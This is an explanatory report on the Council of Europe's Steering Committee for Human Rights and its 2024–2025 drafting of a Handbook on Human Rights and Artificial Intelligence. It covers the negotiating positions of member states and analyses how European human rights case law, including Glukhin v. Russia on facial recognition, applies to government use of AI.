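# The Council of Europe's Steering Committee for Human Rights (CDDH) and its work on artificial intelligence

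## The CDDH and how artificial intelligence reached its agenda, up to 2024

The Steering Committee for Human Rights, or CDDH from its French name, is where the Council of Europe's member states prepare the organisation's human rights texts. Between September 2024 and November 2025 one of its drafting groups, the CDDH-IA, wrote a Handbook on Human Rights and Artificial Intelligence for government officials, which the Council published in April 2026. The Handbook gives guidance on how existing human rights law applies to AI systems. It creates no obligations beyond those that come from treaties, as the bodies responsible for those treaties interpret them.

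### The Council of Europe and its two main human rights treaties

The Council of Europe, often confused with the European Union (EU), is a separate and older organisation, founded in 1949 and based in Strasbourg. It has 46 member states, including every member of the EU, according to a Council leaflet of July 2024. The United Kingdom, Türkiye, Ukraine and Switzerland belong to the Council but not to the EU. The EU can pass laws that apply directly in its member states, such as the 2024 AI Act. The Council of Europe, which has no such power, drafts treaties that bind only the states that ratify them and adopts non-binding recommendations.

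The Committee of Ministers takes the Council of Europe's decisions. Its members are the foreign ministers of all 46 member states, but ambassadors in Strasbourg act for them on most matters. It adopts treaties and recommendations, sets up the committees that draft them, and approves the budget. It also checks whether states carry out the judgments of the European Court of Human Rights.

That Court applies the European Convention on Human Rights (ECHR), a 1950 treaty to which every member state is a party. The ECHR protects civil and political rights, such as the right to a fair trial, respect for private life and freedom of expression. Anyone who believes that a state has violated one of these rights can complain to the Court after trying the remedies available in that state. A judgment binds only the state that lost the case, but other governments know that the Court will probably reason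 the same way in a similar case against them. Nobody can bring a case against a private company before the Court, but a state can lose a case for failing to protect people from a company. This is because the Court reads many ECHR rights as including a positive obligation, a duty to take steps to protect the right.

The European Social Charter (ESC) covers economic and social rights, including rights to work, health, social security and housing. States choose, within limits, which of its provisions to accept. The European Committee of Social Rights (ECSR), a body of independent experts, monitors compliance by reading the reports that governments submit. For states that have agreed to the procedure, it also decides collective complaints from trade unions, employers' organisations and certain NGOs. Individuals cannot complain to it, and its decisions lack the binding force of a Court judgment.

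### How the CDDH works

The Council of Europe's *Steering Committee for Human Rights (CDDH)* (2021), which sets out the committee's terms of reference for 2022–2025, invites each government to send representatives "of the highest possible rank in the field of human rights". Each state has one vote. In practice many of the members are government agents, the lawyers who defend their state before the Court. According to the list of participants in the Council of Europe's *Report 109th meeting* (2023), all eight members of the CDDH's bureau, the small group that prepares its meetings, were agents, deputy agents or officials who represented their country in Strasbourg. The committee therefore knows the case law very well, but the people who write the Council's guidance on what the ECHR requires also spend much of their working lives arguing that it requires less than applicants claim.

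Others may attend without a vote, including the Court itself, the Parliamentary Assembly (made up of members of national parliaments), the EU, and five observer states, among them the United States and Japan. The 2021 terms also admitted a few named NGOs, including Amnesty International and the International Commission of Jurists. The operation is small. The plenary meets twice a year for four days, and the 2023 budget allowed about €136,000 for those meetings, €169,000 for working groups, and a secretariat of five and a half posts.

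The Committee of Ministers sets the CDDH's programme through terms of reference, which usually run for four years and list numbered "deliverables" with a deadline for each. The CDDH can propose changes while the list is still a draft. According to the Council of Europe's *Report 98th meeting* (2023), the plenary examined the draft terms for 2024–2027 and proposed changes before the Secretary General, the organisation's chief official, presented the draft to the Committee of Ministers.

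Drafting groups do most of the writing. The plenary sets up a group, gives it a task, elects its chair and selects the states whose experts attend at the Council's expense (ten for the AI group). The group works through successive drafts, often starting from a text by a member acting as rapporteur, and sends the result back to the plenary, which reviews it closely. At its meeting from 28 November to 1 December 2023, the CDDH went through a draft report on the judges of the Court and a draft toolkit for assessing how emergency measures affect human rights, reading both paragraph by paragraph before adopting them (Council of Europe, *Report 99th meeting*, 2023).

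The plenary can also hold a group back. At the same meeting, members disagreed about whether the group on the environment should draw conclusions on the need for a new legal instrument. The Council's director general for human rights warned that a study without conclusions could complicate the Committee of Ministers' decision. The CDDH nonetheless told the group to examine every option and remain neutral. A committee of 46 governments that prefers consensus will tend to settle on cautious wording on contested subjects.

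The legal weight of a CDDH text depends on what happens after it is drafted. Some drafts go to the Committee of Ministers, which may adopt them as its own declarations, recommendations or guidelines. On 27 September 2022 it adopted two recommendations, on the environment and on trafficking for labour exploitation, and guidelines on preventing violations of the ECHR, according to the Council of Europe's *Report 97th meeting* (2023). Such texts carry the political authority of 46 governments but are not legally binding, although the Court sometimes cites them when it interprets the ECHR. Other texts remain the CDDH's own, such as the report on judges, which the Committee of Ministers received only for information. The CDDH also negotiates instruments that will bind the states that ratify them, notably the agreement by which the EU is to join the ECHR. When the CDDH set up the AI group, it asked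 for a "CDDH Handbook", so the text was intended from the start to rank below a recommendation.

### The Council's AI work from 2018 to 2024

Several other parts of the Council of Europe had written about AI before the CDDH did. The European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice (CEPEJ), which helps states improve their court systems, adopted an Ethical Charter on AI in judicial systems in December 2018. The charter sets out five principles for justice ministries, courts and the companies that build tools for them.

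In January 2019 the committee that oversees Convention 108, the Council's data protection treaty, issued guidelines on AI and data protection. They contain separate advice for policymakers and for AI developers, manufacturers and service providers.

In May 2019, the Council of Europe Commissioner for Human Rights, an independent official, issued *Unboxing artificial intelligence*, which sets out ten steps for national authorities. The steps include human rights impact assessments, public consultation and independent oversight. Authorities did not have to follow them, because the Commissioner's mandate was to promote awareness of human rights and advise governments.

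In April 2020 the Committee of Ministers adopted a text with more standing, Recommendation CM/Rec(2020)1 on the human rights impacts of algorithmic systems. The media committee, CDMSI, had overseen its preparation. The recommendation is addressed to member states, and its guidelines cover first the obligations of states and then the responsibilities of companies.

A Council of Europe brochure (2023) lists 2020 Parliamentary Assembly texts on seven AI-related subjects, from policing to brain-computer interfaces. The Assembly also called on the Committee of Ministers to draw up a binding instrument.

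Preparations for a treaty on AI had already begun in 2019, when the Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI) was asked to examine whether one was feasible. CAHAI published its feasibility study in December 2020, and *Artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy, and the rule of law* (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2021) adapted much of it into a primer. CAHAI completed its mandate on 3 December 2021 (Council of Europe, 2024), having produced a paper on the possible elements of a legal framework. According to EU Monitor, CAHAI wanted negotiators to consider national supervisory authorities, preferred to leave specific problems such as deepfakes to other instruments, and suggested a non-binding model for impact assessment alongside the treaty. The Council of Europe later developed such a method, called HUDERIA.

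A successor, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI), took over on 1 January 2022 to negotiate the text, with a deadline of 15 November 2023 for the draft. The 46 member states negotiated alongside the EU, the five observer states and six other countries, including Australia, Argentina and Israel. Another 68 representatives of civil society, academia and industry also took part. The work ran past its first deadline, and the Committee of Ministers adopted the resulting text, known as the Framework Convention, on 17 May 2024. It is the first binding international treaty on how AI affects human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

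### What was left for the CDDH

The Framework Convention creates new obligations for states that choose to join it. The ECHR already binds all 46 member states, and the ESC binds each state to the provisions it has accepted. The Council of Europe's *Handbook on Human Rights and AI* states on its opening page that the two older treaties set basic standards even in areas the Framework Convention does not cover, and for member states that never join it. An official who buys a system to sort benefit claims or asylum files already has to comply with these treaties.

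The earlier texts met only part of that official's needs. CEPEJ had written about courts, and the Convention 108 committee about personal data. The Commissioner's ten steps were deliberately short. CM/Rec(2020)1 came closest because it starts from states' obligations under the ECHR, but it gives general guidelines and does not review the case law sector by sector. Other committees were meanwhile preparing texts on medicine, discrimination and the rights of the child. This left room for a practical guide to what the Court and the ECSR have already decided, written for policymakers who may know little about either human rights law or AI.

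The CDDH also reviewed other committees' drafts. The Council of Europe's 2024 leaflet describes the CDDH's function in AI as ensuring that standard-setting is compatible with the ECHR as the Court interprets it. The CDDH began this work before the Handbook. In December 2022 it discussed how the "Zero Draft" of the AI treaty dealt with human rights, identified three broad areas of concern, and appointed Tim Kolk, Estonia's agent before the Court, as its representative to CAI. Kristīne Līcis, then the CDDH's chair, raised the concerns at CAI's meeting of 31 May to 2 June 2023, and the CDDH's representative presented amendments. Later in June, Kolk told the CDDH that CAI was still debating the treaty's scope, content and follow-up mechanism, and that the outcome might affect how relevant the concerns remained.

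### The request for a handbook and its two deadlines

The Committee of Ministers requested the Handbook in 2021, as deliverable 16 in the CDDH's terms of reference for 2022–2025. The entry gives only a title and a deadline of 31 December 2024, and does not define an audience or scope. The deadline fell in 2024–2025, the half of the programme that the ministers had approved only provisionally. The extract that created CAI, the Council of Europe's *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* (2021), comes from the same Committee of Ministers document, so the governments commissioned a new treaty and a guide to existing treaties together. The 2021 request for the Handbook appears to be the first. The secretariat's draft of the next terms, the Council of Europe's *Elements for the CDDH terms of reference 2024-2027* (2023), classed the Handbook as work carried over from the existing programme.

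The Council of Europe's brochure of March 2023 is consistent with this. It refers to a "Handbook on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights by 2024" and attributes the task to "the Committee" without specifying which one. The subject and year match deliverable 16, so this is almost certainly the CDDH. The brochure mentions another handbook due in 2024, but that one covers the use of digital technologies by public administrations.

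Months later, the secretariat's draft of 2 June 2023 appears to have moved the Handbook's deadline from the end of 2024 to the end of 2025, without explanation. By then the Committee of Ministers had decided to end all its committees' 2022–2025 terms early, at the end of 2023, and replace them with a new four-year programme, so every unfinished deliverable was open to rescheduling. The AI treaty was also unfinished, and at its meeting of 27–30 June 2023 the CDDH put off deciding how to proceed with the Handbook until its next session, "in the light of developments" in CAI's negotiations.

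No document from the period gives a reason for the extra year. The most likely reason is that the CDDH was waiting for the treaty, since a handbook finished while CAI was still negotiating would have had to describe the Council's main AI instrument from an unfinished text. The timing counts slightly against this explanation, because the new date was in a draft several weeks before the plenary agreed to wait. The secretariat may have anticipated the problem, or it may have been spreading out a crowded programme, since the same draft also appears to change the deadline of an unrelated report on a protocol to the ECHR.

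The Committee of Ministers adopted the new terms on 23 November 2023. The Council of Europe's *Draft annotated agenda and draft order of business* (2023), issued four days later, gives the Handbook's deadline as 31 December 2025. The CDDH then created the CDDH-IA and elected Alfonso Brezmes, Spain's agent before the Court, to chair it. It made the group's preparation of the Handbook "subject also to the results of the work" of CAI.

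The Council of Europe's *Terms of reference for the CDDH Drafting Group on human rights* (2024) omits the condition, which had by then served its purpose. The document is dated 4 July 2024, seven weeks after the treaty's adoption. The group's one-sentence mandate is to draft a handbook by the end of 2025, based on developments in member states, the Council of Europe and other international organisations. The ministers had left the handbook's readership, structure and choice of case law open in 2021, and the CDDH now left those decisions to the group.

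## Drafting the Handbook, September 2024 to November 2025

The CDDH-IA held five three-day meetings between September 2024 and October 2025. Its mandate left it to decide what kind of handbook to write and for whom. Alfonso Brezmes of Spain chaired the group. Tim Kolk, who had followed the treaty negotiations for the CDDH, became vice-chair.

The Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2024) for September lists delegates from 13 states at the first meeting. Between 14 and 16 states sent delegates to the second, fourth and fifth. Neither France nor Italy is on the attendance lists for these four meetings. Most delegates came from justice or foreign ministries, and several worked in the offices that defend their governments before the Court. Azerbaijan sent two officials from its State Security Service to each of the last two meetings. Few delegates held technical posts, so the group relied on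 outsiders to explain the technology.

Two bodies from outside government commented on the drafts in detail: the Conference of INGOs (CINGO), which represents international NGOs at the Council of Europe, and the European Network of National Human Rights Institutions (ENNHRI), which brings together the public bodies that monitor human rights in each country. Staff from other Council committees, including those on AI and data protection, also followed the work. The UN refugee agency and Frontex, the EU's border agency, attended in April 2025, when the group discussed immigration.

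### What the group took from the experts

On 25 September 2024 the group heard eight experts, whose remarks appear in the Council of Europe's *Summary of the exchange of views with external independent experts* (2024). Marko Grobelnik, an AI researcher at Slovenia's Jozef Stefan Institute, explained that developers use data to build a model, a compressed and often opaque representation of that data, which an AI system uses to turn new inputs into outputs. He said that even expert operators often do not fully understand advanced models, which makes it hard to hold anyone accountable for the results. When a member asked about this "black box" problem, he replied that the OECD's widely used definition of an AI system does not cover explainability.

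The group adopted the Framework Convention's definition of an AI system, which closely follows the OECD's, so it had to address explainability separately. The March 2025 draft defined explainability as the capacity to give sufficiently understandable explanations of why a system produces its outputs, "subject to technical feasibility". That wording comes from the treaty's explanatory report, not from Grobelnik, but it allows for the problem he described. It also leaves open what an authority should do when no adequate explanation is feasible. Germany wanted to add that patients' informed consent in medicine depends partly on explainability.

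Another member asked whether AI could misuse language without human involvement. David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute warned against treating AI systems like people, and called them statistical tools incapable of intentional misuse. The draft's introduction referred to AI's potential to threaten human rights. The United Kingdom similarly wanted it to refer to the use of AI systems instead, because the threat comes from how people design and use them.

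Miriam Kullmann, a labour law professor and member of the ECSR, suggested organising the material by theme and bringing different rights together. At the same meeting the group chose to work by sector instead of by right. In November it engaged Kullmann as a consultant on economic and social rights. She and Alberto Quintavalla of Erasmus University Rotterdam had both described the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which tax authorities used algorithms that disproportionately flagged non-Dutch and dual nationals for fraud.

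Thomas Schneider, who had chaired the treaty negotiations, thought the Handbook could explain to readers their rights and how to obtain redress, as the Council's earlier guide for internet users had done. The group followed only part of this advice. It chose government officials and policymakers as the audience, but included effective remedies among the issues common to every sector, alongside privacy and non-discrimination.

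### Two outlines in three weeks

The first outline, the Council of Europe's *Draft Handbook on human rights and artificial intelligence* (2024), is dated 24 October. It listed nine sectors, from policing to taxation, and included a separate part on private actors and national security. The second half of that part would have covered how the Court's case law might apply to uses such as AI-driven mass surveillance.

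The group revised the outline at its second meeting. The new version, the Council of Europe's *Handbook on human rights and artificial intelligence* (2024), is dated 15 November. It dropped the part on national security, moved business into the general chapter under positive obligations, and put housing and taxation on a list of postponed sectors, along with democratic processes and public administration. The group also widened the scope beyond current uses of AI to those "reasonably in prospect".

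The introduction would now mention the relevance of EU law "without analysis". The outline does not explain the restriction, but the likely reasons are that the Council of Europe has no authority to interpret EU law and that several active members of the group are outside the EU.

At the same meeting, the group appointed Sofia Kastranta, a legal counsellor at the Greek foreign ministry, as rapporteur. According to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2024) for November, the group asked her to start with the introduction, the general issues and the sections on justice, healthcare and social services. It also sent member states a questionnaire asking for real examples and information on how their legal systems were responding to AI.

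### How firmly to state governments' duties

Six states, CINGO and ENNHRI sent comments on the first draft. The Council of Europe's *Compilation of comments received on the Draft Handbook on human rights* (2025) collects these comments and is dated 3 February, the day before the third meeting. The United Kingdom made about 40 comments, many of them aimed at softening the text.

The draft introduction stated that the ECHR and the ESC "remain fully applicable in the context of AI" and that states "must align" their legal frameworks with both treaties. The United Kingdom suggested "remain relevant" for the first phrase, because member states have implemented the treaties in different ways. It accepted "must" but wanted the sentence to refer to member states and "their obligations", partly because other bodies of law, such as the law of armed conflict, may apply. It also wanted the Handbook presented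 as one way of meeting those obligations, not as definitive guidance.

Some of these objections concerned the law more than the tone. The draft listed sanctions against those who violate the ECHR among the steps that positive obligations can require. The United Kingdom replied that a state's duty is to have adequate mechanisms for imposing sanctions, whether or not it uses them in a particular case, and that protecting a right does not always require legislation. These were reasonable corrections, because the draft itself described positive obligations as duties of conduct, not result. The wording "remain relevant" is harder to defend, because the ECHR binds a state whatever technology its officials use, and differences in national implementation do not change that.

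CINGO thought the draft was already too weak, calling it "generally inconclusive" and doubting that it would tell governments more than they already knew. It wanted examples from the case law to show officials how much discretion the margin of appreciation gives them. ENNHRI asked the group to name national human rights institutions as possible independent overseers, because the draft referred only to "oversight mechanisms". It also disputed the draft's statement that the Court had not yet addressed AI's impact on human rights, citing *Glukhin v. Russia*, a 2023 judgment on facial recognition.

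The next draft adopted at least one British suggestion. The February text explained how human rights standards "apply" to AI, and the next draft changed this to "may apply", as quoted in the Council of Europe's *Compilation of comments received on the Draft Handbook on human rights* (2025) of 28 March. That draft also cites *Glukhin* in a passage on border surveillance. The adopted Handbook is non-binding guidance, which is roughly the status the United Kingdom wanted.

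### Duties concerning business

The February draft declared states accountable for failing to "regulate and control" businesses that violate human rights. The United Kingdom objected that governments do not usually control businesses unless they own them. It also questioned the draft's citation of *Ilaşcu and Others v. Moldova and Russia*, in which the Court was discussing when a state has jurisdiction. It was right that this was an odd case to rely on, but the draft cited better ones a few lines later, including *López Ostra v. Spain*, on environmental harm from business activity.

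The section also set out a series of duties before explaining that states generally have a wide margin of appreciation in regulating business. The United Kingdom found this order contradictory and wanted the passage on the margin moved up, which would have changed how officials read the duties.

The United Kingdom made a weaker objection when it wrote that it "wouldn't recognise a business having human rights (only individuals)". The ECHR allows companies to bring cases, and the draft cited two that they had brought: *Anheuser-Busch v. Portugal*, on property rights, and *Axel Springer v. Germany*, on a publisher's freedom of expression. Companies' rights matter for AI because a developer may invoke its property rights in trade secrets when someone demands an explanation of its system. The draft recommended that courts and regulators weigh the two interests, and cited the Committee of Ministers'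 2020 recommendation against using trade secrets to obstruct accountability. The United Kingdom reserved its comment on the paragraph about companies' rights until it had consulted internally.

The United Kingdom wanted the draft to say more about what companies themselves should do. The draft came close to equating their responsibility with obeying labour and environmental rules. The United Kingdom pointed out that under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a non-binding standard, companies should avoid causing or contributing to harm throughout their operations. Germany also asked for the UN wording, under which states "protect" human rights and businesses "respect" them, and for a mention of HUDERIA, since that method addresses private actors. ENNHRI strongly supported including a section on business. The section stayed in, and Brezmes presented it to the CDDH with the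 rest of the draft in November 2025.

### The Framework Convention and EU law

According to the February draft, the Framework Convention exempts three areas: national security, research and development, and national defence. Türkiye replied that only defence is exempt without conditions. Czechia worried that officials would think they had "a free hand" in national security, and proposed a sentence reminding them of their obligations under the ECHR and the ESC. CINGO wanted the draft to include the treaty's caveat that national security activities must respect international human rights law.

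CINGO also called the lack of sections on national security and law enforcement "unacceptable". The November outline did include law enforcement, but Kastranta had not yet drafted that section. The complaint about national security was stronger, because the group had removed that topic from the plan. By March some of it was back in the draft section on law enforcement, which covered intelligence services and "national security operations".

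Germany asked the group not to give the impression that the Framework Convention "lags behind the ECHR" in substance, and to describe the treaty's scope neutrally. The draft stated that the treaty does not automatically apply to private actors and that states may choose to extend it to them. The United Kingdom, though wary of firm language elsewhere, pointed out that states "shall" address risks from private actors, although they can choose how. It opposed a different passage, which it read as obliging parties to the treaty to comply with instruments such as the Council's updated data protection convention.

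The restriction on EU law was hard to keep to. The draft referred to possible bans on "high-risk" AI applications under the Framework Convention. Germany wanted the term removed because it comes from the EU's AI Act, and many non-EU negotiators had rejected that law's categories. Yet Germany also wanted the business section to mention the Act's rules on assessing risks to fundamental rights. Türkiye asked for a reference to the Act's obligations for general-purpose AI models. CINGO asked for an analysis of conflicts between the legal frameworks, although the outline had ruled out such an analysis.

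The published Handbook opens by reminding readers that the ECHR and the ESC apply beyond the scope of the Framework Convention, which is close to what Czechia and CINGO wanted on the main point.

### From the full draft to adoption

The group had consulted specialists in criminal justice, education and employment at its third meeting, according to the Council of Europe's *Summary of exchange of views with experts of the 3rd meeting* (2025). By April, Kastranta had drafted the technical chapter and the text on the remaining four sectors: law enforcement, immigration, education and employment. The group examined these drafts alongside the revised earlier text, according to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2025) for April. It dropped the planned concluding chapter and moved some of its content to the introduction. It also added democratic processes back as a sector and heard from a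 member of the Venice Commission, the Council's advisory body on constitutional law. It had still not decided how to use the states' replies to the questionnaire.

In June the CDDH became concerned about overlap with other committees. It told the group to ask those committees whether the Handbook was consistent with their own AI work, and was prepared to consider a later deadline if it was inconsistent (Council of Europe, *Meeting Report* for June, 2025). The group did not need the extra time. On 7–9 October it amended the new section on elections and referendums, changed the other chapters, and adopted the whole draft, leaving only editorial revision to the secretariat (Council of Europe, *Meeting Report* for October, 2025).

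The CDDH examined the draft Handbook paragraph by paragraph at its meeting of 24–27 November 2025, along with written and oral amendments. Türkiye expressed reservations about the use of the concept of gender. The CDDH left these out of the Handbook "due to the nature" of the text, presumably because states have little need to record reservations to a non-binding document. The Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2025) for November lists no changes to the draft, but it mentions "certain amendments" to a study on impunity adopted at the same meeting, so any changes to the Handbook may have been minor. The CDDH adopted the Handbook, sent it to the Committee of Ministers for information, and declared the CDDH-IA's work complete about five weeks before the deadline.

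## How the adopted Handbook applies human rights case law to AI

The committee version of the Council of Europe's *CDDH Handbook on Human Rights and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), dated 12 January, has 222 numbered paragraphs and more than 430 footnotes. It begins with technical terms such as autonomy and explainability. A part on general principles then covers the ECHR, the ESC and what states must do about business. The rest deals with eight areas of government: justice, policing, immigration, elections, healthcare, welfare, education and employment. The section on each area lists common uses of AI, discusses the rights affected and ends with a reading list.

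The Handbook had almost no AI judgments to draw on, so it bases most of its argument on older cases about wiretaps, fingerprints, polluting factories and electronic filing. It acknowledges in note 49 that the European Court of Human Rights "has yet to directly address AI". In the introduction, the CDDH says it is not predicting how the Court will decide future cases.

### Whether the Court has now ruled on AI

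Note 49 probably still holds in December 2026. In the *Background paper for the Judicial Seminar 2025* (November 2024), staff of the European Court of Human Rights described the case law on AI as still in its initial stages. The newest rulings in the Court's *Article 8*, a running list of cases on private and family life, date from April to July 2026 and concern matters such as a compulsory hospital birth and a security agency's refusal to disclose whether it held files on people. There is no sign of a judgment directly on AI under Article 8 or any other article.

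The same note cites *Glukhin v. Russia*, the 2023 judgment on facial recognition, as a case about technology with AI features. Joldoshev, in a paper also titled *Glukhin v. Russia*, calls the judgment the Court's first step into the age of AI surveillance. Both descriptions are fair. Facial recognition is a form of AI, but the Court ruled on how the police used it, and the result did not depend on how the software found its matches. The Court has still not decided what a state owes to someone harmed by a biased or unexplainable model, which is the question officials most need answered.

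A national court came closer in 2020, when the Hague District Court examined SyRI, a Dutch system that used an algorithm to identify possible welfare fraud. The court found that SyRI and the legislation behind it failed the necessity and proportionality requirements of Article 8 of the ECHR, which protects private life. The Handbook cites the ruling only briefly, in the section on welfare. The ruling deserved more space because it shows a court applying a general article from 1950 to an algorithm, which is what the Handbook asks officials to do.

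### The doctrines that connect old cases to AI

The Court treats the ECHR as a "living instrument", interpreting it in light of present-day conditions, and the ECSR does the same with the ESC. As evidence, the Handbook lists rulings on intercepted data, biometrics, the internet and facial recognition. The drafters expect both bodies to treat AI the same way. That is a safe expectation, but it establishes only that the treaties cover AI, not which uses they forbid.

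Positive obligations matter most when someone other than the state causes the harm. A state may have to pass specific rules, take practical steps against foreseeable risks, or have a mechanism for imposing sanctions. This wording is close to what the United Kingdom wanted during the drafting. From these obligations the CDDH concludes that states may also have to assess and reduce the risks of AI systems. The word "may" is appropriate because the Court expects only reasonable measures within a state's resources.

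The margin of appreciation varies with the subject. The Court usually accepts a government's choices on social spending unless they are "manifestly without reasonable foundation". But it demands "very weighty reasons" when a rule treats people differently because of characteristics such as race, sex, nationality or disability. A government therefore has considerable freedom to decide who receives housing benefit, but much less to use software that scores applicants by nationality.

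The Handbook also repeats a warning from *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom* (2008) that a state claiming "a pioneer role" in new technology bears special responsibility for striking the right balance. The European Court of Human Rights background paper opens with the same sentence. Applicants are likely to quote it against governments that advertise their ambition to lead in AI.

Some rights, such as the prohibition of torture, allow no exceptions. States may restrict others, including privacy, freedom of expression and freedom of assembly, if the restriction passes a test with three parts:

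- It must be lawful. Domestic law must provide a basis for it, and that law must be public, clear enough for people to foresee its effects, and equipped with safeguards against arbitrary use.
- It must pursue a legitimate aim, such as public safety or the prevention of crime.
- It must be necessary in a democratic society. This means that it answers a pressing social need, is proportionate to the aim and, according to the Handbook, uses the least restrictive means.

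### Facial recognition at a protest

In 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-sized cardboard figure of the dissident Konstantin Kotov. The figure held a banner saying that Kotov faced up to five years for peaceful protests. According to Privacy International's *ECtHR rules Russian use of facial recognition illegal*, the police used facial recognition to arrest Glukhin several days later. He was fined 20,000 roubles (about €200) for failing to notify the authorities of his demonstration. Russia had left the ECHR by the time of the judgment, but the European Court of Human Rights still had jurisdiction because the events took place before it left.

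An official who wants to use the technology on a crowd of protesters can work through the same test. Its use would clearly interfere with private life, because the Court treats police storage of personal information as an interference. In *S. and Marper*, which concerned fingerprints and DNA that the British police kept from people who had not been convicted, the Court also said that safeguards matter more when the police process data automatically. Footage of a protest is especially sensitive because it can reveal political opinions.

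To be lawful, the operation needs detailed rules on when and how the police may use the system, with stronger safeguards if it works live. The Handbook takes its fullest list of safeguards from *Big Brother Watch v. the United Kingdom* (2021), a case about the interception of communications. When the police intercept messages in a criminal investigation, the law must specify:

- which offences justify it
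- whose communications they may intercept
- how long it may last
- how they handle the data
- what precautions apply when they share the data
- when they must erase it

The Handbook leaves readers to apply this list to cameras. For facial recognition, that would mean specifying which offences justify a search, who goes on the watchlist, how long the cameras run, who sees the matches, which agencies receive them and when the police delete them. The list comes from cases about targeted interception, but scanning every face in a station is closer to bulk interception, the main subject of *Big Brother Watch*. The Court set out a longer list for bulk interception, with more on independent authorisation and review. That list would suit this kind of scanning better, but the Handbook omits it.

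They do cover supervision in general terms. The Court prefers supervision by a judge, but accepts another body if it is independent of those carrying out the surveillance and has enough power to control them. A judge who approves requests without checking the facts does not satisfy Article 8.

States can usually show a legitimate aim, since the police can point to preventing crime or disorder. Russia lost on necessity because, according to the legal blog Strasbourg Observers, the Court found no pressing social need to use facial recognition. Glukhin's protest was peaceful and threatened nobody, as Digital Watch's *ECtHR ruled that intrusive facial recognition technology violates freedom of expression* notes. The Court unanimously found violations of Article 8 and of Article 10, on freedom of expression. It was also concerned about a chilling effect, since people may stay away from protests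 for fear of being identified and arrested.

The judgment's scope is less certain. Palmiotto and Menendez Gonzalez, in *Facial Recognition Technology, Democracy and Human Rights*, emphasise its strongest statement, that using such intrusive technology is incompatible with the values of a democratic society. Cocito (2024), in *Glukhin v. Russia*, concludes that the Court found facial recognition highly intrusive but not in itself incompatible with fundamental rights. Cocito's reading is more convincing, because the Court would have had no reason to ask for detailed rules and safeguards if it thought every use unlawful. Using facial recognition to track down a peaceful protester over a minor offence therefore fails the test, however good the legislation, while using it to search the same crowd for someone suspected of a violent crime might pass.

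Readers of the Handbook would struggle to work this out, because it draws several principles from *Glukhin* without explaining what Glukhin did or what happened to him. The omission is a serious weakness in a guide for non-specialists, because the facts would show officials how close their own plans come to something the Court has condemned.

### Evidence and access in the courts

The section on justice reports that 160 AI systems are in use or being tested in the justice systems of Europe and other participating countries. None of those reported in Europe decides cases without human supervision. The main right involved is the right to a fair trial under Article 6, which includes "equality of arms", meaning that each side must have a reasonable opportunity to present its case without being at a disadvantage.

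*Sigurður Einarsson v. Iceland* (2019) is the closest the Court has come to AI evidence. The prosecution had used an e-discovery system, software for searching large collections of documents, and the defendants complained that they could not see the full collection. The Court accepted that refusing access to at least one set of data raised an issue under Article 6. But it found no violation, because the prosecution did not know what the full collection contained either and the defendants had never formally sought a court order for access.

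The Handbook concludes from this and older cases on disclosure that parties should know what role an AI system plays in their case, how it operates and how it might affect the outcome. It adds that defendants will probably need to be able to challenge the system's scientific validity, biases and errors. These conclusions are sensible, but *Einarsson* gives them only modest support. The defendants lost, partly because the prosecution did not know what the undisclosed material contained either. The same reasoning could favour the state in AI cases, where software may discard a document that would have helped the defence before the prosecution sees it. Judge Pavli discussed the use of AI systems in a partly dissenting opinion, which the Handbook mentions in a footnote without explaining the argument.

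*Xavier Lucas v. France* (2022) is a stronger precedent, although it did not involve AI. Technical faults in e-Barreau, an online filing platform, prevented the applicant from submitting a document electronically. The French Court of Cassation ignored these practical obstacles, and the European Court of Human Rights found a violation of the right of access to a court. The same reasoning would apply if a court insisted that people use a faulty AI tool and refused to accept paper. The Handbook also calls for human oversight of decisions, but for this it cites the updated data protection convention, which is not yet in force, rather than a judgment of the Court.

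### Disinformation in elections

The right to free elections in the ECHR covers the choice of the legislature. It generally excludes local elections, most presidential elections and referendums, but other rights, especially freedom of expression, still apply to those votes.

The main recent authority is *Bradshaw and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2025), in which three politicians complained about the British government's response to alleged Russian interference in elections. The Handbook cites the judgment as authority that disinformation is a serious threat to democracy, although its effect on voters is hard to measure. It also cites the judgment for the point that a state may have to take specific measures to protect itself, though there is no clear international consensus on what those measures should be. The Handbook's four footnotes to the case do not mention that the Court found no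 violation, which is relevant to an official deciding how much the ECHR requires.

Following the Venice Commission, the Handbook advises states to prohibit and punish deceptive political deepfakes, and says that restrictions should generally target particular content. It would accept a general ban on an AI system that had repeatedly spread false information to influence election results, if the ban were proportionate and strictly necessary. The Court has not required any of this, but the advice may influence later judgments because the Court has given particular weight to the Commission's code on elections.

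### From polluting factories to AI companies

The Handbook approaches AI companies through the duties of the states that regulate them. It takes most of these duties from cases about pollution and industrial danger:

- *Fadeyeva v. Russia* (2005), on pollution from a steelworks, asks whether the authorities could reasonably have acted to prevent or end the harm.
- *Guerra v. Italy*, on a chemical factory, and *Vilnes v. Norway*, on North Sea divers, require states to ensure that people receive essential information about dangers. In *Vilnes* the Court added that this includes risks that have not yet materialised.
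- *Taşkın v. Turkey*, on a gold mine, requires studies of the likely effects before the authorities take a decision.
- *Öneryıldız v. Turkey*, on a fatal explosion at a rubbish tip, requires procedures for identifying failures and the errors of those responsible.

The Handbook suggests that the question from *Fadeyeva* could apply to a state that fails to deal with algorithmic bias or opaque decisions. Governments have a wide margin in regulating business, but this margin narrows as the threat to people's rights becomes more serious. If some individuals bear a heavy burden for everyone else's benefit, the state must justify this with detailed and rigorous data. The ECSR took a similar approach in *Marangopoulos Foundation for Human Rights v. Greece*, where it considered that a state can be responsible for failing to stop violations even when it does not run the business.

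The comparison works well in one respect, because a chemical plant and an AI company are both private operations whose risks outsiders cannot easily judge, so the public depends on the state to investigate and warn. Harm from AI is harder to prove, since a job applicant may not know that software rejected the application, whereas someone living beside a steelworks knows where the smoke comes from. In its section on elections, the Handbook acknowledges that courts may struggle to establish cause and effect when harms are "diffuse and collective", but it does not consider what this means for the pollution cases.

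The Handbook's section on welfare offers a partial solution. When the authorities alone know the relevant facts, the Court can require them to disprove the claim, and the Handbook says this would "arguably" apply to AI. Two of the judgments it cites, *Salman v. Turkey* and *Anguelova v. Bulgaria*, concerned deaths in police custody. Their reasoning could plausibly extend to a benefits office that runs its own scoring system. It is harder to apply when a private company runs the system, because the authorities may know as little as the applicant.

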